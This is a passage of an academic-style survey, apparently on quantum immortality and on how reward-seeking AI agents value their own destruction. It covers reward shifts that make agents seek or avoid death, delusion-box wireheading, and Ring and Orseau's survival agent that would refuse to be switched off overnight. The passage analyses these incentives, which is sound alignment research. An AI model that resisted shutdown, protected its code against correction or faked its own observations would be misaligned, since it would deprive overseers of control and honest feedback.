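Lewis reached a broader conclusion in a lecture of June 2001, "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", which appeared in print in 2004, after his death. (The title refers to Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment about a cat in a box that fills with poison if an atom decays.) Lewis began with a rule for believers in many worlds, which is to divide your expectations among the future branches in proportion to their intensities. He took this to be a rule about which *experiences* to expect. Being dead is not an experience, so, as the University of Manchester's *David Lewis science fiction part 2* explains, he left out the branches in which you are dead and divided all the expectation among the others:

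expectation of a branch = its intensity ÷ total intensity of the branches in which you experience something

Suppose an accident kills you in branches with a total intensity of 0.90, cripples you in branches with 0.09, and leaves you unhurt in branches with 0.01.

| Outcome | Intensity | Expectation by the plain rule | Expectation by the corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | 0.90 | 90% | left out |
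| Crippled | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |
| Unhurt | 0.01 | 1% | 10% |

By the corrected rule you should never expect to die, because you always survive in some branch. But the correction removes only death, and it multiplies the probability you should give to being crippled by ten. After a second accident of the same kind, you should give only a 1% probability to still being unhurt. Over a long enough life, nearly all the remaining intensity belongs to branches in which you are disabled, mentally infirm and always close to death, and have outlived everyone you knew. Lewis thought that believers in many worlds should find this terrifying, and he considered it a reason to hope that they were wrong, though not a reason to think so.

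This makes his version harder to dismiss as wishful thinking. It also applies to any danger with an outcome that somebody survives, however improbable, and not just to a gun.

### From "if anything" to "something"

An engineer connects the bolt above the robot to a device that measures a spin with even odds. If the result is up, the bolt holds and a green lamp comes on. If it is down, the anvil falls and crushes the robot before its next picture. Let E mean that the robot experiences something afterwards, and G that it sees the green lamp. Then

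P(G) = P(G | E) × P(E)

P(G | E) is 1, since the robot will see the green lamp if it sees anything. This is true whether there is one world or many, and nobody disputes it. But P(G) is also 1 only if P(E) is 1, and with this device P(E) seems to be one half. The argument for survival depends on inferring "I will experience something" from "if I experience anything, I will experience surviving". Sober also assumed that the prisoner facing the firing squad would be there to observe, but he assumed it after the shots, whereas the robot would be assuming it before the device operates.

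Under many worlds, some robot that remembers standing under the anvil is certain to see the green lamp. This seems to supply the missing premise, but it can't be what raises the robot's expectation of seeing green from 50% to 100%. Suppose the engineer removes the anvil and has the device turn on a red lamp when the spin is down. Some robot is still certain to see green, yet everyone agrees that the robot should expect green with 50% probability. So the extra 50% must come from leaving the branch where the robot is destroyed out of the calculation, and the reason for leaving it out has to be Lewis's claim that an agent can only expect experiences.

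*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a recent defence of expecting to survive, distinguishes two questions. The first is what will happen, which the ordinary rule about intensities answers. The second is where you should expect to find yourself, given that you will have successors somewhere, and only the branches that contain a successor are relevant to it. The paper compares the second question with "If I have a child, what sort of home could I provide?", because branches in which you have no child don't affect the answer.

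The comparison is apt, but it supports the other side. Someone can work out what home they would give a child without any reason to expect one. In the same way, the robot can be certain that any successor it has will see green and still give half its expectation to the branch where the anvil falls and it has no successor. The distinction shows that the belief in survival is consistent with quantum mechanics. But the robot could give the same answer to the conditional question in a single world, where that answer would be no comfort.

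*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* concedes that there may be no objective fact about which question a person should care about, and turns to psychology. It imagines fusion reactors that, according to the best current physics, should trigger vacuum decay and destroy everything within five minutes, but have been running for more than twenty years. Their users would be frightened at first, but after decades of ordinary life most would come to expect survival. The paper counts this in favour of their attitude. This is weak support, because the survivors would become just as calm in a single world that had been extraordinarily lucky, and their calm would be no evidence about the next five minutes.

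### Getting into the box

The philosopher Peter Lewis reached a result similar to the one above in 2000. He imagined that somebody invites you to spend an hour in the box with Schrödinger's cat, where you have a 50% chance of being poisoned. If you refuse, you risk a punishment that is unpleasant but not fatal. He argued that many-minds theories, close relatives of many worlds, imply that you should get in, since your only successor will come out unharmed. He meant this as an objection to the theories.

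In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, Papineau considers three reasons to count only the outcomes that a successor experiences, and rejects all three.

One argument is that only experiences have value, so a branch without any can be ignored. But you can reasonably care whether your garden flourishes after your death, even if nobody will ever see it. And if a branch is valuable because it contains your future experiences, a branch without them is worse. The argument would also justify too much, because it would let people who believe in a single world ignore the risk of death.

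Papineau calls the second mistake premature renormalisation. Somebody who comes out of the box can give survival a probability of 100%, because they are in a branch where they survived. It doesn't follow that they should have given it 100% before they went in, when their branch led to both outcomes.

Third, branches might exist only where a mind experiences them. There would then be no branch in which the poison works, and nothing to fear. But the usual versions of many worlds separate branches by physical processes, which don't need an observer.

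The second reply is the most contentious. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* objects that it assumes survival has an objective probability beforehand, whereas on the many-worlds view everything that can happen does, and there are only intensities. The two sides disagree about how to turn those intensities into expectations. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the corrected rule. Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, replies to Lewis and argues that many worlds can account for probability rather better than conventional thinking does.

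The plain rule also avoids a jump in probability that the corrected rule produces when the timing changes slightly. Suppose the robot under the anvil gets one last picture before it is crushed. Both rules assign that picture a probability of 50%. If the engineer makes the anvil land a thousandth of a second earlier, just before the picture arrives, the plain rule still assigns 50% to the branch where the anvil falls. The corrected rule assigns that branch zero, so a robot using it would be certain it was safe.

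### Fewer survivors each time

Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, traces the error to confusing the measure of consciousness with the effective probability of an outcome. The measure of consciousness is roughly the number of minds having a certain experience. In the many-worlds interpretation, it is proportional to the intensity of the branches that contain them. The effective probability of an outcome is the measure of minds that see it divided by the measure of all minds at that time. If an experiment kills no one, the total stays the same, so the two quantities rise and fall together and are easy to confuse. When people die, the total shrinks, so the two need not change together.

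| Runs of the device | Measure of robots seeing green | Share of the remaining robots that see green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 100% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 100% |

The last column stays at 100% because both the survivors and the total halve each time. Mallah argues that the middle column is the one that matters, and that halving it is in every practical respect the same as a 50% chance of death.

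He supposes that the bullets kill slowly, so that the unlucky copies of the experimenter bleed to death over several minutes. During that time, half of the copies are unharmed and half are dying, and the experiment was obviously a bad idea. The survivors gain nothing once the others have died. Instant death would leave physically identical survivors, so its outcome can't be any better.

He thinks the corrected rule could be right only if the survivors' measure rose to make up for the deaths. But nothing that happens in one branch affects the physics of another, so consciousness cannot move between them. A rise would also have odd consequences for safe experiments. If the "up" branch alone held as much consciousness as there was before the measurement, then a safe measurement, which leaves an observer in the "down" branch as well, would double the total, and measuring a spin would create as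 much human life as having a baby.

Mallah's argument is persuasive about what happens to the population of survivors, but less conclusive about what any one of them should expect, since somebody who cares only that *some* successor exists can accept every number in the table. He grants that rationality doesn't dictate what a person should care about. But he reports that every believer he questioned wanted more conscious life among their copies and had not realised that the experiment would reduce it. He had a practical reason for pressing the point, because some people in online discussions had considered trying the experiment.

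### What ten clicks would show

Tegmark's claim that a survivor would have strong evidence for many worlds could be right even if nobody should expect to survive. Mallah argues against it by counting people. Suppose that 200 out of 10 billion people try the experiment once. About 100 survive, whether there is one world or many. A person's effective probability of being a survivor is therefore about 100 in 10 billion under either theory, so finding that you survived does not favour one theory over the other.

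He allows one exception. If you were the only observer who had ever existed, and you survived many runs, your survival would support many worlds. In a single world, almost certainly nobody would have been left, while in many worlds somebody was bound to be. The case of the million planets also depended on whether some observer was certain to be left. You would still have no reason to try again, because the next run would halve your measure like all the others.

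Papineau also objects that many worlds guarantee a survivor but don't guarantee that it will be you. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that after the experiment "I" can only refer to the survivor, so there is nothing more to learn, unless each person has some essence beyond their body and memories. Most believers in many worlds reject such essences. This reply is a real difficulty for Papineau's objection, but not for Mallah's, which requires only that we can compare amounts of consciousness.

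### Deaths that take time

Tegmark does not expect to live forever. Bruce (2004), in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, quotes his three conditions for the experiment: the random event must be quantum, the victim must die before he can learn the result, and the experiment must be virtually certain to kill him rather than injure him. Few accidents or illnesses meet all three. (Bruce doubts that the first is needed, since chaotic processes quickly magnify quantum differences into large ones.) Tegmark suspects that in old age his brain cells will fail a few at a time, and that he will gradually become so much less aware of himself that his final death will change little.

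The robot could meet the second condition more easily than a person could, because an anvil can crush it between two pictures. A battery that runs down over a week and dims the pictures would be more like Tegmark's example of old age.

Gradual death shows that the quantum gun is a poor model of ordinary dying, but it doesn't give anyone who accepts Lewis's correction a reason to expect their experience to end. As Mallah told Tegmark, a version of you that fades away in one branch doesn't affect the versions that remain fully conscious in others. The last trace of awareness also either continues or stops, and the corrected rule leaves out the branches in which it stops. A person who has almost faded away should then expect to remain barely conscious or to recover, but never to lose consciousness completely. This is close to the future that Lewis feared. The reason to expect an end must therefore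 be that the correction is wrong.

Mallah also argues against immortality in general, from the fact that we find ourselves at ordinary ages. If you were going to live for 80 years and then for another 8 million, with your measure undiminished, only about one moment in 100,000 of your life would fall within the first 80 years. If the afterlife were infinite, the share would be zero. Tegmark accepts an informal version of this, and says that if the argument for immortality were flawless, he should expect to be the oldest person on the planet. Mallah's reasoning treats the present moment as a random draw from all the moments of a life. This is a form of self-sampling, and it is as open to dispute as the doomsday argument. It also does not rule out an endless future in which the measure keeps halving, because nearly all of the conscious moments then come early. Mallah accepts that such a future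 could exist, but says it would not be immortality in any meaningful sense.

### Müller's observers

In *Law without law* (2019), the physicist Markus Müller arrives at something like immortality without using many worlds. He begins with observers instead of a world. An observer is a state, represented by a finite string of bits that records everything in the observer's memory and present observations, whether conscious or not. From any state x, the observer moves to a longer one, x0 or x1. The chance of each is its conditional algorithmic probability, which is given by Solomonoff's mixture, M, after normalisation.

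These are chances, not beliefs. Müller's example is an insect crawling over the edge of a table. The insect has a large chance of moving into a state in which it experiences falling, even if it is too simple to believe anything.

The two chances always add up to 1, so every state has a next state. Müller asks whether the observer will die some time and answers that the process never ends.

He then has to explain why there seems to be a world. If an observer's bits come to follow some simple, computable law, the observer can predict them by modelling a process that would generate them, and the observer calls this process the external world. Suppose Alice has such a world and meets Bob in it. A locator function, which serves as a bridge hypothesis, takes the complete state of Alice's world at some moment and returns Bob's string of bits.

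Bob's next bit now has two sets of probabilities. One comes from Alice's world through the locator function and describes what she will see happen to him. The other is algorithmic probability, which determines what Bob himself will experience. Müller proves that as Bob's string grows, the two sets approach each other with probability 1 according to Alice's world, so in the long run she and Bob share a world. But his theorem requires the locator function to return longer and longer strings forever, which means Bob has to survive indefinitely and forget nothing.

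### Bob and the meteorite

In Müller's illustration, a meteorite is heading for Bob, and in Alice's world it has a 99% chance of hitting him. The locator function keeps returning Bob's states if the meteorite misses, but returns an empty string or junk if it hits. One could redefine the function to return something else after a hit, but no choice is natural, and any choice would make the function more complicated.

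So in Alice's world, Bob's possible next states have a total probability of only 0.01, which makes the distribution over them a semimeasure. Both outcomes are possible for Alice, but Bob must have a next state, so according to Müller the branch in which the meteorite hits is irrelevant to him.

Whether Bob is certain to see the meteorite miss, as Tegmark's experimenter is certain to hear a click, depends on how small his chance of survival is. M is a mixture of many possible laws, and after a long shared history Alice's world may have nearly all the weight, but never all of it. Suppose it has 99.9%, and the remaining 0.1% belongs to laws under which Bob always has another state.

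| Bob's chance of survival in Alice's world | Contribution of Alice's world | Contribution of other laws | Chance that Bob's next state follows Alice's world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.00999 | 0.001 | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0% |

If the chance is 1%, Bob will probably see a near miss, but if it is one in a million, something else will almost certainly happen to him, even though nothing in his past favoured the laws that then apply. Müller says that Alice's world loses its relevance for Bob at that point.

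It is unclear what Bob would see instead. For the robot, one of the laws that take over would be Zeros, the program that prints black pictures after the crash, while Silence would drop out because it prints nothing. But which of the programs that never stop printing has the most weight depends on the choice of universal computer. Müller accepts only predictions that are the same for every choice, so he leaves Bob's fate open.

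He is also cautious about the claim that Bob survives in the ordinary sense. Each state in his theory contains all the earlier ones, so an observer can't forget anything. Müller calls these postulates deficient. He would prefer a theory in which a state can be followed by one with less information, but he doesn't yet know how to define the probabilities for it. He thinks the conclusion that Bob would survive and remember is probably an artefact of this defect. A meteorite would presumably erase much of Bob's memory, and his path through the possible states would then start afresh. So Müller expects that quantum suicide, or its equivalent in his theory, would not work.

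### Two uses for the missing 0.99

Martin and colleagues would interpret the missing probability of 0.99 as Bob's chance of dying, while Müller divides it among Bob's other possible states. They agree about everything Alice will see and about Bob's experiences while he is safe.

Experiments are unlikely to settle the matter. In 99% of cases Alice sees Bob die, whichever of them is right. If the meteorite misses, Bob sees it miss, which is consistent with both views. Bob would have evidence for Müller's version only if he found himself somewhere quite unlike Alice's world just after the impact, and he could not tell her. Gaps in experience don't settle it either. A robot that has been switched off overnight has evidence that some physical states come with no percept, but Müller's theory allows for such gaps, because "next" means next for the observer, however much time passes for others. Mallah's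 argument from ordinary ages relies on counting moments of experience, but Müller denies that such counts determine what an observer will see.

Müller argues that if his theory made correct predictions about ordinary physics, we could trust it more in exotic cases. His main reason for believing it, given in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017), is that Solomonoff's predictions approach those of physics wherever physics supplies definite probabilities. But the convergence theorem behind this holds for M both before and after normalisation. A rival theory could use unnormalised M for the chances, treat any missing probability as the chance that an observer has no next state, and recover the same long-run laws for observers who keep receiving bits. Success in ordinary physics would support both theories equally. Müller assumes that Bob must have a next state,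 and none of his results would show that this is true.

The choice therefore depends on whether the world or the observer comes first. If Bob's brain produces his experience, a meteorite that destroys his brain leaves nothing to produce the next state, and the missing probability is his chance of dying. If states come first and the world is only a pattern in them, the world can't end the series, though it is still unclear why the series must be endless. A finished theory that allowed forgetting might reduce the disagreement. If a crushed Bob always moved to the empty string in such a theory, with no memories and no connection to anything he had done, Müller could say that Bob had started again, and Martin and colleagues could say that he had died. They would then disagree more about whether the observer is still Bob than about what happens.

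## How should the probability of destruction enter a decision?

Suppose the robot has somehow arrived at a good estimate of its danger. If it stays at its bench, there is a 30% chance that the anvil will destroy it and a 70% chance that it will finish a job worth 10. If it rolls aside, it is safe but can only do a job worth 6. Let x be the value of being destroyed. Staying is then worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × x = 7 + 0.3x

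If x is 0, staying is worth 7 and the robot should stay. If x is −10, staying is worth 4 and the robot should roll aside. The estimate is 30% in both cases, so the robot can't act on it without a value for x.

An agent that seeks rewards has no obvious source for x, because its rewards come with its percepts. Its designers have decided what a picture of a finished job is worth, and perhaps what a black picture is worth, but a moment without a percept has no reward, not even a reward of 0. If the designers simply let the agent add up the rewards it receives, this amounts to setting x to 0. If the robot instead maximised its average reward per picture, the time after its destruction would be left out of the average, and one excellent picture would be better than a thousand good ones.

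### Adding a constant to every reward

Martin and colleagues work out what a value of 0 implies for an agent that knows its true chance of death after every action. If an action is certain to kill the agent at once, every possible next percept has probability 0. The action's value is then a sum in which every reward is multiplied by a probability of 0, so the action is worth 0 whatever the rewards are.

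Two theorems follow if the agent always has some action with a value other than 0. If no reward is negative, that action is worth more than 0, so the agent never chooses certain immediate death (Theorem 7). If every reward is negative, any action that might keep the agent alive is worth less than 0, so it chooses certain immediate death whenever it can (Theorem 8).

An engineer could therefore reverse the robot's behaviour by accident. One engineer might score its work from 0 to 1, and another might count its faults on a scale from −1 to 0. In the usual theory these are the same task, because subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every plan equally. This is no longer true if some plans end sooner than others. Let γ_t be the weight the agent gives to step t. Adding a constant c to every reward changes the value of a plan by

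c × Σ γ_t × P(a percept arrives at step t)

Adding a constant c to every reward changes a plan's total more the longer the agent survives, so a positive c acts as a bonus for surviving and a negative c as a penalty. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless, because death still has a value of 0 and every other value keeps its sign.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this effect as a safety device. An artificial agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, and so might never become powerful enough to threaten people. They call the proposal tentative and admit that a suicidal agent is a risk unless it has a fairly safe way to end its life. The device would also fail if the agent expected the crash to break its camera rather than end its experience. If it assigns most of its probability to seeing black pictures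 after the crash, each with a reward of −1, it expects to gain nothing by being crushed.

Designers can prevent the reversal by adding an explicit death-state and moving its reward up or down with all the others. They must then choose that reward themselves.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the danger is not certain. In a workshop version of it, the robot repeatedly chooses between a job by the wall, with a reward of 1, and a job under the anvil, with a reward of 2. Each time it chooses the anvil, the probabilities it assigns to its possible next percepts add up to only 1/2. The robot weights its first reward by 1/2, its second by 1/4, its third by 1/8 and so on. These weights add up to 1, so always working by the wall has a value of 1.

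If the missing probability is the chance of death, a robot that always works under the anvil has a 1/2 chance of receiving its first reward, a 1/4 chance of receiving its second, and so on. That plan is worth

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

so the robot should work by the wall.

If the engineer subtracts 0.8 from both rewards, the wall's reward becomes 0.2 and the anvil's becomes 1.2. The value of choosing the wall is then 0.2 and the value of choosing the anvil is 1.2 × 1/3 = 0.4, so the robot works under the anvil. Both rewards are still positive, but Theorem 7 rules out only certain death, and here the robot has an even chance of surviving each time. The robot's choice changes when the engineer has subtracted 0.5, well before either reward becomes negative.

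*On the Computability of AIXI* replaced an older formula that conditions on surviving forever, and which gives work under the anvil an even lower value. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, rewards received before death count for nothing under that formula, so a robot that dies at step 50 gets no credit for the first 49. The robot has no chance of surviving endless work under the anvil, so that plan is worth 0. Any plan with a constant risk of death, even one in a million per step, is also worth 0, so the agent could not distinguish a slightly risky life from a very dangerous one.

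### The worst case over missing forecasts

If the missing half represents ignorance instead of death, the plan has a range of expected values, one for each admissible way of dividing that half among further percepts. Wyeth and Hutter use a rule called the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. If f is the total weighted reward and is never negative, then

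Choquet value of f = ∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, for b from 0 upward

Here ν(f ≥ b) is the probability that the semimeasure ν guarantees to a total of at least b, however the agent divides the missing part. For the semimeasures in question, the integral equals the worst case over all admissible distributions p:

Choquet value of f = the lowest expected value of f under any admissible p

In the workshop, the lowest reward on the scale is 1. If the forecasts stop before the first percept, the robot will still receive at least 1 at every step, for a total of 1. If they stop after one reward of 2, the total is at least 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 1.5. If they stop after two such rewards, it is at least 1.75. The integral adds up these layers:

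| Range of total reward | Guaranteed probability of reaching it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1/2 | 0.5 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| 1.5 to 1.75 | 1/4 | 0.25 × 1/4 = 1/16 |

The contributions continue to shrink by a factor of four, so the total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. This is more than 1, so the robot should now work under the anvil. It expects to do no worse there than at the wall, because even after a missing forecast it expects a reward of at least 1 per step, which is what it would get at the wall.

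Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value equals the usual value when no reward is negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. So if the engineers extended the reward scale down to 0, the value of the anvil would fall from 4/3 to 2/3 and the robot would go back to the wall, even if they never gave a reward of 0.

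An advantage of the rule is that adding a constant to the whole scale never changes the robot's choice, because it changes every plan's worst case by the same amount. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone is not a reason to assume the worst. An optimist could assume the best admissible case, in which the anvil yields 2 at every step. Normalisation gives the same figure because it removes the missing half.

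| Treatment of the missing half | Wall | Anvil | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, keeping the rewards already received | 1 | 2/3 | Wall |
| Death, counting only endless lives | 1 | 0 | Wall |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | Anvil |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | Anvil |

The right figure depends on why the probability is missing. If an engineer puts 1,000 robots to work under anvils that crush half of them each time, about 500 will receive a first reward and 250 a second, and their totals will average 2/3, so a robot that expected 4/3 would be wrong. But if the half is missing because one of the robot's forecasting programs is stuck in a long calculation, no robot is in danger and 2/3 is too low. The robot has the same number in both cases, so it needs another reason to think the number measures a danger.

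### A value for each finished history

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a more flexible way to value death. Their designers choose a function u that gives a utility to every history, including each one that ends. If P(h) is the probability that the robot's history is exactly h and then stops, a plan is worth

Σ P(h) × u(h), over all finite histories h, plus the expected utility of the endless ones

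If u(h) is the sum of the weighted rewards in h, this gives the usual value. The designers could instead assign a utility of 10 to any history that contains a picture of a locked door. The robot might then accept a fair chance of being crushed after turning the key.

Their proof that a best plan exists requires u to be continuous. Roughly, this means that anything that happens late enough, including an ending, must make very little difference to the utility. Without this condition there may be no best plan. Suppose an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

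The continuity condition excludes some reasonable attitudes to death. If a robot loses 10 units of utility whenever it is destroyed, whether tomorrow or in a million years, its utility function is not continuous, so the proof does not cover it. The proof does cover a robot that minds its destruction less the later it comes.

### Four agents that can be overwritten

An agent's goal gives it some attitude to death, even if the designer never thought about death. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares agents with four different goals in a world that can overwrite their code. A machine outside the world runs whatever code the agent currently has. Observations never stop, so destruction means that another program replaces the agent's original one.

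Each agent also has a delusion box, which is anything that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. The robot would have one if it could fix a screen over its lens and display whatever pictures and rewards it liked.

The first agent seeks reward, so it sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. After that, it can lose reward only if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the only possible replacement is a simpleton, a program that always sets the box to 0. The agent then gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

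This depends on what the simpleton does. If it left the box set to 1, the rewards would continue after it took over, and the agent would have no reason to prevent the takeover. The agent's apparent desire to survive comes entirely from the rewards it expects its replacement to receive.

The goal-seeking agent wants its observations to meet some condition once, as soon as possible. It could fake those observations with the box, but it would then stop seeing the real world and might miss a threat to its code. Ring and Orseau expect it either to pursue the goal honestly or to use the box after making itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. It may prefer the box if pursuing the goal honestly is dangerous. Because meeting the condition counts only once, its utility function gives it no reason to protect itself afterwards.

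This problem is worse for an agent whose goal is to predict its observations correctly. It can use the box to show itself something perfectly predictable, such as an endless row of zeros. If a simpleton took over and let the real observations through, the predictions would start to fail, so the agent has a reason to protect its code. To do that it must watch for danger, but observing a complicated world leads to wrong predictions. Ring and Orseau think the agent may therefore have a strong incentive to use the box.

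The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible, so it gains little from a box whose output it chose itself. It protects its code because it must stay intelligent to keep finding surprises. But it can't simply hide somewhere safe and dull, because it would learn nothing there. Ring and Orseau conclude that this is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designers intended, though the threat of death makes it more timid.

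They also describe a pure survival agent, which scores 1 whenever its code is intact. Suppose it comes to believe that an action will delete its code for one step, after which the world will restore it. The agent will never try that action again, even if the belief is false and the action would have taught it something useful. For example, a robot with this goal would refuse to let anyone switch it off overnight.

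Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results rather than proving them, and their arguments about survival cover only simple cases with one possible replacement. They still show convincingly that capable agents need not all share the same desire to survive. However, none of the four agents assigns a value to having no observations, because agents in this world always receive them.

### Valuing the world instead

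The delusion box tempts three of the agents because their utility depends on what they observe. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the states of that model. Hibbard compares this to a dog owner who can't see the dogs but is content because the owner believes they are resting in the kitchen.

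If h is the agent's history, q its model, and z a possible series of hidden states, then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where u_q gives the utility of each combination of history and hidden states. In Hibbard's first example, the world contains three hidden switches that follow a regular cycle, except that chance disrupts it on 1% of steps. The agent sees two of the switches and scores when its action matches the third. It could overwrite what it sees, but it would then have to guess from old observations, which become less reliable with every step. Hibbard proves that it leaves its observations alone. If the cycle were perfectly regular, an agent that had learnt it would lose nothing by blinding itself.

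Hibbard was not trying to solve the problem of death, and this change alone doesn't solve it. The agent still works out the value of a plan by adding up over its possible future observations. If its model leaves some probability missing, that part of the future again counts for nothing, even if the dogs are still in the kitchen. The agent has to add up over possible histories of the world instead. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the successive states of the world, a plan is worth

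Σ P(w₁, w₂, w₃, … | plan) × U(w₁, w₂, w₃, …)

The workshop is always in some state, whether or not the robot receives a picture of it. A heap of scrap on the floor is one such state, and U assigns it a value just as it does a dusty shelf or an open window.

Suppose the robot values the door being locked overnight at 10 and being intact in the morning at 3. To lock the door it must pass under the anvil, with a 30% chance of being crushed on the way back. Going has an expected value of 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 12.1 and staying has a value of 3, so the robot goes. If the locked door were worth only 0.5, going would have an expected value of 2.6 and the robot would stay.

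Adding a constant to U can't change either decision, because it raises the utility of every possible history of the workshop by the same amount. The robot may also avoid destruction to achieve its other aims, since a destroyed robot can't lock the door tomorrow. A commenter on *Solomonoff Cartesianism* expected an updateless agent to avoid the anvil for a similar reason, unless it had very strange preferences.

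A robot that values only the physical world can also ignore whether black pictures follow the crash, which it has no way to find out. The programs Zeros and Silence make different predictions about the pictures, but they describe the same workshop at every moment, so each plan has the same value under both. The robot does need to know how likely the anvil is to fall and what would happen to the door, and it can learn about both by watching other anvils and doors.

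The robot still needs a bridge hypothesis to learn which workshop it is in, because its only evidence is its pictures. It must also use the model it has learnt to identify the things it values. Hibbard suggests giving an agent specifications to match, such as a name, a description and photographs, and accepts that the search may fail. A wrong match can be fatal. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

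If the robot cares about its own experience, it also needs the bridge for its values. Suppose it values endless darkness at −10 and the absence of experience at 0. With odds of 8 to 1 for Zeros, x is about −8.9, so staying at the bench is worth about 4.3 and the robot should roll aside to the job worth 6. If a different programming language reverses those odds, x is about −1.1, staying is worth about 6.7, and the robot should stay under the anvil.
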